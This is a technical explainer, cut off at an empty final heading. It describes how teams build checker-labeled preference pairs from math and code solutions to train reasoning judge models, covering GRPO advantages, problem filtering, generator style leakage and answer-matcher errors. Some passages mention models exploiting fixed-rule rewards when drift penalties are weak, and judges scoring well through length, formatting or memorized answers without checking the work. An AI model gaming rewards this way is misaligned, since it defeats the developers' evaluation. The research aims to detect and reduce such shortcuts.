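# Building checkable preference pairs from math and code solutions to train judge models

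## What a judge model is and why its training pairs should be checkable

A reward model is a model that grades text written by another model, usually a large language model. Developers use reward models because training needs grades faster than people can supply them. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely. A reward model provides that number when no simple rule can. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several answers and to compare systems.

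The usual training material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. A standard reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a response. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on the subject, training fits the scores to a formula for paired comparisons known as the Bradley-Terry model:

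probability that chosen beats rejected = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of chosen − score of rejected))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training raises this probability across all the pairs in the set. The resulting model runs quickly and takes little compute, but its scores come without reasons, which *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists as a weakness of such models.

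A judge does the same job by writing text. Here, the term means a language model that reads a problem and two solutions, reasons about them in writing, and then names the better one. Writing out the reasoning lets the model redo a calculation before it decides. At first, people prompted general chat models to do this, but the judges discussed below were trained for the task.

*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) starts from the problem that reasoning judges take a lot of computation to run, and they also take a lot to train. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained score-only models and reasoning judges on the same human-labeled pairs. The score-only model took 30 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, and the reasoning judge took 3,264 hours. On RM-Bench, a test that asks for the better of two responses, the best score-only model reached 82.4% and the reasoning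 judge 82.7%. Even that small gain depended on a starting model that could already reason well. When the team started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model and the base of their score-only models, the reasoning judge reached only 72.5%. Lambert still writes in 2026 that judges of this type tend to trail score-only models on the standard tests. They are probably most useful on problems where working out which answer is right takes several steps.

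### One pair, from problem to reward

Here is a short word problem. Nora buys 5 packs of 8 pens and gives 3 pens to each of 6 friends. How many pens does she have left?

A generator, meaning the language model from which candidate solutions are sampled, writes several attempts. Here are two of them:

- **Solution A.** The packs hold 5 × 8 = 40 pens. Nora gives away 3 × 6 = 18 pens. She has 40 − 18 = 22 left. Answer: 22.
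- **Solution B.** The packs hold 5 × 8 = 40 pens. Nora gives away 3 + 6 = 9 pens. She has 40 − 9 = 31 left. Answer: 31.

The problem comes with a stored reference answer, 22. A program called a checker compares each final answer with it and labels A correct and B incorrect. This produces a preference pair with A as chosen, without anyone having to read either solution.

The judge now receives the problem and both solutions, without the label or the reference answer. Language models pick each word partly at random, so the judge gives different judgments of the same pair on different tries. In one judgment, it recomputes the pens given away, gets 18, points out that B added instead of multiplying, and names A. The reward is 1. In another, it notes that both solutions find 40 pens and subtract correctly, calls B tidier, and names B. The reward is 0. This verdict reward is 1 for naming the better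 response and 0 otherwise, exactly as in *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

A third judgment might name A because 22 "looks more reasonable". It also earns 1.

### How the reward changes the judge

The algorithm that turns these rewards into training is usually group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models to solve math problems. Applied to a judge, one round goes like this:

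1. Sample a group of judgments, say eight, for the same pair.
2. Give each one its verdict reward, 1 or 0.
3. Compute the mean and the standard deviation of the eight rewards.
4. Give each judgment an advantage, a number that compares it with its group.
5. Adjust the judge so that judgments with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage of judgment i is

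Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose six of the eight judgments name solution A. The mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75. The standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), about 0.43. Each right verdict gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, about +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.43, about −1.73. Other outcomes follow in the same way:

| Right verdicts out of 8 | Advantage of a right verdict | Advantage of a wrong verdict |
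|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none |

The rarer outcome always gets the larger adjustment. When all eight verdicts agree, every reward equals the mean, so the pair provides no training signal.

GRPO became attractive because it uses the group's mean reward to estimate what reward to expect. Proximal policy optimization, the older standard method, trains a second network of similar size to make that estimate. To keep training stable, GRPO caps how much one update can gain by shifting a word's probability and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. Researchers still disagree about details such as dividing by the standard deviation, which Lambert notes gives extra weight to items where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Some variants drop the division.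 *JudgePanel* (2026) trains its judge on several rewards and normalizes each one separately before adding them up.

Every word in a judgment receives the same advantage, even when a bad argument happens to reach the right verdict. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) formalizes this for models that solve problems. It defines separate indicators for correct reasoning and a correct answer, and the reward depends only on the answer. The difference between the two matters more for a judge than for a solver, because a solver that guesses the answer to a math problem will almost always be wrong, while a judge that picks between two solutions at random earns an average reward of 0.5.

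### What a wrong label does, and who can supply right ones

The verdict reward compares the judge's choice with a label, so it can be no more accurate than the label. If someone had stored 31 as the reference answer in the example of Nora's pens, the checker would mark B as chosen. A competent judge might still name A in seven of eight judgments. By the table above, those seven sound judgments would each get −0.38, and the one careless judgment would get +2.65. The better the judge, the more strongly a false label reinforces each of its rare mistakes, unless it makes none, in which case the pair has no effect.

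Mislabeled pairs are common in some collections. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of labels are noisy in HelpSteer, a carefully annotated set, and 47.8% in SHP, which draws on online forums. According to the paper, reward models tend to memorize the errors, and later reinforcement learning amplifies them.

Preference labels traditionally come from people, which makes them expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10. Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 dataset used three to five annotators per pair, drawn from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. Even so, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) warns that human annotators may lack expertise in some math and coding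 problems.

Human labels also mix correctness with taste. The HelpSteer3 annotators wrote a short reason for each choice. A keyword count linked 49.4% of the reasons to correctness, 49.5% to coherence and 31.2% to length or detail, with many reasons touching on more than one. For code, length or detail came up in 38.0%, probably because annotators were asked to look for sufficient comments and an established coding style. Annotators were also asked to prefer the clearer or better formatted of two correct answers. That is sensible for training a pleasant assistant, but a judge that is supposed to find errors then gets pairs in which "chosen" can mean either correct or better presented. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown.

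People's preferences are also unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and they were asked only which answer they would rather receive. But annotators also disagree about correctness. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for models that handle images, three annotators judged whether long free-form answers were correct. They were unanimous 61% of the time, and 75% after the organizers improved the instructions.

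Another language model can supply a label for less than a cent, by Lambert's estimate. He describes such labels as low in noise but high in bias, meaning the errors are fewer but systematic, so collecting more labels does not average them away. The labels also limit how good a model trained on them can be. HelpSteer3 notes that GPT-4, which labeled several well-known preference sets, was right on only 86.0% of RewardBench, a widely used test of about 3,000 pairs. Newer models are far better, but a judge trained on another judge's verdicts still inherits its systematic errors, and nothing in the data will reveal them.

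Math and code solutions can be labeled without relying on people or models. A math problem can come with a reference answer, and a programming problem can come with unit tests, small programs that run a solution and compare its output with the expected one. A program can then produce the label at almost no cost per pair, and it gives the same label every time. A "chosen" solution is always one that passed the check. Rewards computed by a fixed rule are also harder to exploit than learned ones, though *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cautions that models still exploit them when the penalty for drifting is weak.

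A program can already tell which math or code solution is right, but a judge trained on those solutions is usually meant for work that a program cannot grade. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) explains that its team trained a judge because a program can grade mathematics and multiple choice but not open-ended helpfulness. Xu and colleagues give long reports as an example of work that answer matching cannot grade. Even in mathematics, a new problem comes without a reference answer. The plan is therefore to train the judge where labels are reliable and then use it where there are none. This plan depends on whether the skill carries over, which is an empirical question.

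### From verifiers to trained judges

Labeling sampled solutions by program is older than reasoning judges. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems much like the one about Nora's pens. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a generator, a version of GPT-3, and labeled each solution by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. On a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest estimate. This improved results about as much as making the generator 30 times bigger. This kind of verifier was later called an outcome-supervised reward model, the name *V-STaR* (2024) uses, because its training signal comes only from a solution's final answer.

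The verifier scored one solution at a time and gave no written reasoning, but Cobbe and colleagues had already run into two problems that would also affect judges. First, some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the labels count them as correct. Second, the verifier may not have checked solutions very thoroughly. It worked well even when it was far smaller than the generator, so the team suspected that it relied on "relatively coarse heuristics". Accuracy also began to fall once the verifier had more than about 400 solutions to choose from. They thought this was because a larger pool is more likely to contain wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

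Judges that reason in text and train without human labels came a few years later. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) started from about 20,000 user requests. For each one, a model wrote a normal answer, then invented a similar but different request and answered that. The second answer served as the rejected one. The judge, built on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, then produced 15 judgments per pair. The team kept one judgment with the right verdict and discarded the pair if there was none. They fine-tuned the model on the judgments they kept, then repeated the process with the improved judge. After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench had risen from 75.4% to 88.3%, compared with 85.6% for the same starting model trained on human-labeled pairs.

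No program checked those labels, which rested on the assumption that a good answer to a different request is a bad answer to the original one. The team also tried a version with GSM8K pairs labeled by final answer, which gives an early hint about transfer. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 78.5% to 83.0%, the best result of the four data sources compared. Accuracy on its difficult chat questions barely changed (58.9% before, 58.8% after). Accuracy on safety questions rose by ten points, but every other source raised it by at least as much, so the math content probably contributed little to that gain. The reasoning gain also calls for some caution, because the HelpSteer3 paper reports that right and wrong math solutions in RewardBench present their final answers in different formats, which lets a judge score well on them without checking any mathematics.

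Self-Taught Evaluators learned only from judgments that reached the correct verdict. J1 and J4R, both from 2025, use reinforcement learning on verdicts, which also makes use of wrong judgments because a wrong verdict gets a negative advantage and becomes less likely. Xu and colleagues explain that judging suits this method because a comparison has only two possible verdicts, "A" or "B", so a program can grade it as easily as a sum. Reinforcement learning also removes the need for example judgments to copy, because the judge learns how to reason by trial and error. Some newer work combines the two approaches. *RightDiff* (2026) has a large teacher model write detailed comparisons for pairs from general conversation, math and code, and discards any comparison whose verdict contradicts the label.

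## Sampling solutions and turning them into pairs

The pair about Nora's pens exists only because two attempts at the same problem ended differently. A training set needs thousands of such splits, and the way to collect them has changed little since Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem in 2021:

1. Choose problems whose answers a program can check.
2. Sample k solutions to each problem from one or more generators.
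3. Label every solution with a checker.
4. Drop the problems whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect.
5. Pair correct solutions with incorrect ones, up to a fixed number of pairs per problem.
6. Remove any text that the judge should not see, such as a generator's hidden reasoning.

The fourth step can discard most of the problems, especially when the generator finds them easy.

### Choosing problems and sampling solutions

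Most teams start with math problems, usually from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The newer DeepScaleR offers about 40,000 olympiad-style problems with answers. The method also works outside mathematics, as long as a program can check the answer. For J4R, Xu and colleagues combined MATH with ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions on reading and logic from professional exams.

Training problems must be kept separate from the problems in judge benchmarks, which often come from the same collections. The J4R team used only the official training portions of its two sources. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained the FARE family of judges on 2.5 million examples and searched their data for word sequences shared with the benchmarks. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested trained judges on fresh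 solutions to both training problems and new problems, and nearly all did worse on the new ones. A judge may partly remember the answer to a familiar problem, which would let it pick the right solution without checking either one.

The generator then attempts each problem k times. Repeated attempts are useful only if they can differ, which depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next word, so every attempt is nearly the same. At temperature 1.0 it picks words with the probabilities it learned in training. J4R sampled 20 solutions per problem from each generator at temperature 1.0. FARE sampled up to 20 per question, varied the temperature (0.0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and so on) and chose the prompt wording at random from a list. A checker then labels the solutions, sometimes incorrectly.

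### How many problems survive

Suppose a generator solves a problem with probability p, and its attempts are independent. All k solutions are correct with probability p^k and all are incorrect with probability (1 − p)^k. Everything else is a mixed outcome:

chance of a mixed outcome = 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

If each of eight attempts at a problem has a probability p = 0.5 of being correct, the chance that all eight are correct is 1 in 256, and so is the chance that all eight are wrong. The other 99.2% of problems have both correct and incorrect solutions to pair. At p = 0.9, all eight solutions are correct 43% of the time, so about 57% of problems have both kinds. At p = 0.99, all eight are correct 92% of the time, and only about 8% of problems have both.

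A mixed-outcome problem usually allows several pairs. If c of the k solutions are correct, each can go with any of the k − c incorrect ones, which makes c(k − c) pairs. There is a short way to get the average. There are k(k − 1) ways to pick one solution and then a different one. The first is correct with probability p and the second is incorrect with probability 1 − p, so

expected number of possible pairs = k(k − 1)p(1 − p)

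| Chance p of solving the problem | Mixed outcomes, k = 8 | Expected pairs, k = 8 | Mixed outcomes, k = 20 | Expected pairs, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 14.0 | almost 100% | 95.0 |
| 0.9 | 57.0% | 5.0 | 87.8% | 34.2 |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 0.55 | 18.2% | 3.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 0.06 | 2.0% | 0.38 |

Suppose a team samples eight solutions for each of 10,000 problems and keeps the problems that have both a correct and an incorrect solution. If p is the probability that a solution is correct, the team would keep about 9,900 problems at p = 0.5, 5,700 at p = 0.9 and 770 at p = 0.99. That is about 8, 14 and 104 sampled solutions per usable problem, respectively. Sampling more solutions per problem recovers some of the lost problems but does not reduce the number of solutions needed for each usable one. "Incorrect" labels are also less reliable when the generator is strong. If the checker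 wrongly rejects 1% of correct solutions, about half of the solutions it labels incorrect at p = 0.99 are actually correct.

Nora's problem would probably not yield a pair with a current model as the generator, because such a model would almost never get it wrong. But the formulas are symmetric, so a generator that solves a problem 1% of the time wastes as much sampling as one that solves it 99% of the time. Xu and colleagues ran into this waste when they built a benchmark for judges. They sampled 20 solutions per problem from GPT-4o but got only 15 valid pairs from two years of the AIME, a hard high-school math competition, so they had to add a second generator.

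In real data, the average success rate says little about how many problems survive. Singh and colleagues sampled 20 solutions per problem from nine generators and recorded the share of problems with mixed outcomes. On DeepScaleR, the weakest generator, Gemma-2-9B, was right in about 17% of attempts, and the strongest, Llama-3.3-70B, in about 50%. If every problem had been equally hard for a given model, the formula would predict mixed outcomes for at least 97% of problems with any of the nine. The actual shares were much lower:

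| Generator, from weakest to strongest on DeepScaleR | Mixed outcomes on DeepScaleR | Mixed outcomes on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 36.1% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 52.2% | 79.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.7% | 58.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 64.6% | 50.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 62.9% | 43.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57.2% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.1% | 34.3% |

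The gap arises because problems vary widely in difficulty. A model that averages 50% solves many problems every time and fails many others every time, and neither group gives a pair. Llama-3.3-70B had the same outcome in all 20 attempts on more than half of the DeepScaleR problems. The same was true of almost two thirds of the problems in MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions that are easier for these models.

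The filter therefore also selects for difficulty. It removes hard problems for weak generators and easy ones for strong generators, so each model's pairs come mostly from problems it solves only some of the time. Switching to a stronger generator without changing the problem pool makes the problems in the training set harder. The set may grow at first, as it did on DeepScaleR up to Mistral-Small-24B, but it shrinks once the generator solves too many of the problems every time.

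### Pairing, capping and cleaning

Suppose a generator gets Nora's problem right in six of eight attempts. That allows 6 × 2 = 12 pairs, but they contain only two wrong solutions, each appearing six times. At a success rate of p = 0.99, a problem with mixed outcomes almost always has seven correct solutions and one wrong one, so all seven pairs contain the same wrong solution.

Without a cap, problems that the generator solves about half the time would also crowd out the rest. By the formula, a problem at p = 0.5 contributes about 25 times as many pairs as one at p = 0.99. A cap spreads training over more problems and more kinds of error. A low cap also gives the judge fewer chances to memorize a problem's answer, which matters because judges have an advantage on familiar problems.

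Teams seem to keep very few pairs per problem. The J4R training set has about 10,000 pairs. With 20 samples per problem, even the most uneven split between correct and incorrect solutions (19 against 1) allows 19 pairs, so without a cap, about 500 problems with both kinds of solution would have filled the set. MATH alone has 7,500 training problems, so the team must have discarded most of the possible pairs. For their benchmark, Xu and colleagues kept one pair per problem and chose the two solutions closest in length, so that a judge could not use length to identify the correct one.

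Solutions from reasoning models also need cleaning, because these models write a long draft, with false starts and corrections, before the solution that the user sees. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced a judge called RRM, used such models as generators and removed the drafts from all solutions. Drafts would make the judge's input much longer, and a judge usually wouldn't have them in later use because many products hide them.

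Unfinished solutions cause a similar problem. When a solution hits the length limit before reaching an answer, the checker marks it wrong, and the judge could learn to reject text simply because it stops mid-sentence. To avoid this, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) discarded all cut-off responses in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a study of the generator habits that show up in preference pairs.

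The last step is to decide which solution the judge reads first. If the correct one came first more than half the time, the judge could earn reward by favoring the first position. For J1, Whitehouse and colleagues included every pair in both orders and put the two versions in the same training batch. The J4R team sampled 32 judgments per pair, 16 in each order.

A finished pair is still useless for GRPO training if all judgments of it agree, as the table of advantages showed. So the generator must sometimes solve the problem and sometimes fail, and the judge must also sometimes pick the right solution and sometimes the wrong one. Singh and colleagues explicitly checked the second condition. They had GPT-4o judge each pair several times to produce training examples for their own judges, and kept only the pairs that it had judged both correctly and incorrectly.

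### Six recipes compared

J1 took its data strategy from EvalPlanner, an earlier judge that Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) trained to write an evaluation plan before comparing two responses, in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. EvalPlanner's math pairs came from a single generator, a Mixtral 8x22B model. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to solve the problem itself before giving a verdict. They used the reference answers both to label the pairs and to reward the judge for solving the problem correctly.

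| Judge | Source of checkable problems | Generators | Samples per problem | Checkable pairs in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner | MATH | Mixtral 8x22B | several | 4,141 of 21,729 |
| J1 | MATH | as in EvalPlanner | several | about 5,000 of 22,000 |
| J4R | MATH, ReClor | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B | 20 | all of about 10,000 |
| RRM | WebInstruct-verified, Skywork-OR1, Big-Math-RL, DAPO-Math | Qwen models of 1.5B and 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | several | about 180,000 of 420,000 |
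| S2J | WebInstruct-verified | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B | several | part of 20,000 |
| FARE | DeepScaleR, MATH and four sets of logic and reading questions | 12 models from 6 families | up to 20 | part of 2.5 million |

The numbers for J1 are rounded. Saha and colleagues counted 17,588 pairs from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot requests, and 4,141 from MATH. Checkable pairs make up about 19% of the data behind EvalPlanner and J1. The rest are chat pairs that no program has checked, made with the method from Self-Taught Evaluators.

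Checkable pairs make up 43% of RRM's pool, but only one in eight of the 32B judge's training examples. Five in eight came from Skywork-Reward, an existing preference set. *Reward Reasoning Model* gives a training mixture for the 7B judge that contains no checkable pairs, so that judge's results provide little evidence about training on them.

S2J's data also come from several sources. Sun and colleagues sampled their own solutions only for knowledge questions. They took the math pairs from an existing set called Math-DPO-10K and added human preferences from HelpSteer3. FARE has the most varied data, including human-labeled chat comparisons and step-by-step error labels. For checkable questions, its developers use a procedure they call "generate-then-grade". They turn the output into both pairs and single solutions to mark right or wrong. Only about a third of FARE's training examples are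 pairs.

Of the six judges, only J4R learned entirely from checkable pairs, so its results are the most direct evidence of how useful such pairs are. But Xu and colleagues did not try to find the best data. They say they chose a simple method from earlier work because they wanted to study the training algorithm. J1 reused the EvalPlanner strategy for a similar reason, since similar data allowed a fair comparison between reinforcement learning and the older training method. The fact that these recipes are common therefore does not show that the choices in them are good.

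Programs are also nearly absent from the table. FARE's main training set includes code comparisons, but they come from existing collections. A later version of FARE for code was trained on 15,000 pairs from AceCoder, a dataset built around automatically written tests. Most of what we can learn from these recipes about checkable pairs therefore comes from problems with short final answers.

### One generator or several

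A judge trained on one model's solutions learns from only one writing style and one set of typical mistakes. Xu and colleagues criticize Self-Taught Evaluators and EvalPlanner for this, so they used 12 generators for FARE, ranging from Ministral-8B to GPT-4.1 and including both reasoning and non-reasoning models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also used responses from a pool of models when training a judge on another model's verdicts. It left out the available responses from a single Llama-3.1-8B model to help the judge generalize.

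The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence is limited. The FARE paper supports it with an earlier comparison in which a judge trained by a simpler method on more data did better across benchmarks than Self-Taught Evaluators. Because the training method and amount of data differed along with the variety of responses, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

Using several generators also creates a risk, because the two solutions in a pair may then come from different models. The judge could learn to recognize the better model's style instead of checking the work. Curci and colleagues worked out how much such a clue can reveal. Suppose one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. Some feature, such as a box around the final answer, appears in a share a of the first model's responses and a share b of the second's. A reader who looks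 only at this feature, and guesses when both responses have it or neither does, finds the chosen response with

accuracy = ½ + ½ × |a − b|

If the first model boxes 90% of its answers and the second 30%, the reader is right 80% of the time without checking any content. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not help, because the gap between their boxing rates stays the same. Even when the overall rates match, one model might use boxes more often in math and the other in code, so boxing still reveals the label within each subject.

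Curci and colleagues measured these gaps in pairs where the larger model's response always counted as chosen. When they paired Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs. Two OLMo 2 models showed almost no difference in length, but their formatting differed. A simple classifier trained on features such as bold text and hash marks in answers to GSM8K problems would rank a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, the figure was 100%.

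The team then trained small chat models on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. Replacing the single pair of generators with nine models improved the average benchmark gain for three of the four trained models. The gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B but stayed close to zero for Mistral-7B. All the gains remained well below those from the original data, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. The experiment is only indirect evidence about judges, because the team trained models to write answers and used model size as the label. But the formula describes the pairs, regardless of which model trains on them.

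Labels from a checker weaken the link between author and label but don't remove it. Suppose a strong generator solves a problem 80% of the time and a weak one 40%, and both contribute equally many solutions. The strong generator then wrote two thirds of the correct solutions but only a quarter of the incorrect ones. If the pairs are drawn at random from this pool, a judge that can only tell the two generators apart is right 71% of the time, by the same formula. If the strong generator always succeeds and the weak one always fails, that judge is right every time.

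Singh and colleagues avoided this by taking both solutions in a pair from the same generator, so that the judge would have to rely on the reasoning and not on the style. A judge that only recognizes authors would then be right 50% of the time, although a model's style may still differ between its own correct and incorrect solutions. The resulting set is smaller, because a problem that one model always solves and another always fails gives no pair. On those problems, a solution's author would also be the best clue to whether it is correct, so losing them is probably for the best. RRM and S2J instead each pooled solutions from two models of different sizes before looking for a correct and an incorrect one, which apparently allowed pairs with two authors.

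Both concerns are reasons to use several generators across the training set but only one within each pair. Singh and colleagues did this with three generators per training set. They also excluded solutions from the model they were training as a judge, because models tend to be biased when they evaluate their own work. Other teams were less strict. S2J and one of the two J4R judges were trained from Qwen2.5-7B, which was also one of their generators.

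### Sampling again as generators improve

A set of pairs contains the mistakes of the models available when it was built. To test how much this matters, Singh and colleagues split their generators into a weak, mostly older group and a strong, mostly newer one. On DeepScaleR, the weak models solved 17% to 26% of problems on a single attempt and the strong ones 42% to 50%. They trained three judges on pairs from each group, using DPO, ordinary fine-tuning on correct judgments, or both.

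Every judge trained on weak generators' solutions was less accurate on strong generators' solutions than on weak generators' solutions. This does not prove that the old training data had become a handicap, because strong generators' solutions may be harder for any judge. They also come from harder problems, since the mixed-outcome filter removes the easy problems that strong generators solve every time.

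The comparison between old and new training data is more informative because both judges are evaluated on the same test. Judges trained on strong generators' solutions always did better on such solutions than judges trained on the older data. The gain was small with ordinary fine-tuning, but with DPO it reached 4.3 points for Ministral-8B and 7.6 points for the 24B Mistral model. Part of the gain may come from the harder problems that the newer pairs also cover. None of these judges was trained with reinforcement learning, so the gain could be larger or smaller for judges like J1 and J4R.

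Judges trained on solutions from newer, stronger generators did almost as well on older, weaker generators' solutions as judges trained on those weaker solutions, and with DPO they sometimes did better. A team that can sample only once should therefore use the newer generators, provided its problems are hard enough that these generators produce both correct and incorrect solutions.

A team that already has a judge can update it instead of training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues took judges trained with DPO on older solutions from weak generators and continued training them on newer solutions from strong generators. For two of the three judges, this closed nearly all of the gap with judges trained from scratch on the newer solutions. On the older solutions, two of the three updated judges did better than judges trained only on the newer ones, and the third did worse.

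## Labeling math solutions by their final answer

A program can check that Nora has 22 pens left, not 31, by comparing two integers. Most competition problems have answers such as fractions, intervals or algebraic expressions, and the same answer can be written in very different ways. These problems are checked with an answer matcher, which makes mistakes. Most are false rejections, where it marks a correct solution wrong. False rejections damage preference pairs more than their overall rate suggests.

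### How answer matching works

Models usually write math in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which `\frac{1}{2}` stands for one half. A typical matcher goes through these steps and accepts the solution as soon as one comparison succeeds:

1. Extract the final answer. The generator's prompt asks for the answer inside a box command, and the matcher reads only what is in the box.
2. Normalize it. Strip dollar signs, extra spaces and some units, and replace variants of a command with one standard form.
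3. Compare the answer with the reference answer, character by character.
4. Compare values. If both are numbers, accept them when they differ by no more than a set tolerance.
5. Test symbolic equivalence. Load both into an algebra program such as SymPy, subtract one from the other, and see whether the difference simplifies to zero.

Suppose the reference answer is (a + 5)(b + 2) and a solution ends in ab + 2a + 5b + 10. The strings differ and neither is a number, so the first two comparisons fail. SymPy then multiplies out the brackets and gets a difference of zero, so the matcher accepts the solution.

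Each step can go wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, cite a case in which the choice of extraction method alone shifted scores on MATH by up to 10 points. Step 4 can even accept wrong answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four matchers, one of which allowed a relative error of 0.0001:

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|

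The matcher allows a harmless error of 0.05 when the reference is 500, but an error of 1 when it is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upward. Counting problems often have large integer answers, and wrong solutions to them are often off by exactly one, so the matcher can label these solutions as correct.

The same matcher returned no result for 12.7% of equivalent answers because the algebra program could not parse them. A pipeline that treats these failures as rejections will label correct solutions as incorrect. A team building pairs can instead discard any solution for which the matcher returns no result.

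### Correct answers that matchers reject

The following answers are equivalent, or close enough that a person would normally accept them, but at least one rule-based matcher rejected each one. Most of the examples come from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), and the second and seventh come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| What differs | Reference answer | Solution's answer |
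|---|---|---|
| Missing unit | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Different unit | π/4 | 45° |
| Interval or inequality | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Several answers | 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 |
| Order of a list | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Order of terms | (1 − p²)/3 | (−p² + 1)/3 |
| Notation for counting | C(n, 4) | n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 |
| Wording | Any odd number of participants | odd |
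| Rounding | 1.27% | 1.3% |

Matching rules could handle most of these rows, but some rules would cause new errors. A matcher that accepts 1.3% for 1.27% will also accept 1.3% from a solution with a small arithmetic mistake. A matcher that ignores the order of a list will handle a set of solutions correctly, but it will also accept a point whose coordinates are swapped.

Many rejections have more trivial causes. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection was an error. The four matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For Math-Verify, a popular library from Hugging Face, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the default configuration. For example, it accepted one half but rejected one half followed by a period. A second configuration gave a different result from the default on 49.9% of the rewrites, so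 "we used Math-Verify" is not enough information to reproduce a set of labels. These percentages don't measure how often matchers fail on real solutions, because models don't produce each kind of rewrite equally often.

Huang and colleagues measured failures on real solutions. They took 1,000 problems from each of four math collections, had models solve them, and asked GPT-4o whether each final answer matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 of these judgments and almost always agreed with GPT-4o. The team then ran three rule-based matchers on the solutions from the strongest generator, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and later repeated the test on WebInstruct-verified, a collection that also covers subjects such as physics and finance. The table gives each matcher's recall, the share of correct answers it accepted:

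| Matcher | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The VERL matcher mostly compares strings, while the other two parse LaTeX, which probably explains most of the gap between them. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was at least 0.98 everywhere, so an answer that a rule-based matcher accepts almost certainly agrees with the reference.

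The last column matters for judges because both RRM and S2J take problems from WebInstruct-verified. A team that labels solutions to those problems with rules alone would mark about half or more of the correct ones incorrect. Recall also fell as generators became stronger. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because strong models solve complex problems that weaker ones cannot, and the answers to those problems are harder to match.

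None of these figures cover mistakes in the reference answers, because GPT-4o compared each solution with the reference and did not solve the problem. If the stored answer to Nora's problem were 31, solution B would become the chosen one. If no attempt made B's mistake, the matcher would reject every attempt and the filter for mixed outcomes would remove the problem. A wrong reference therefore does harm mainly when a generator makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the reference, which is quite likely for problems with a tempting wrong answer.

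### How label errors enter pairs

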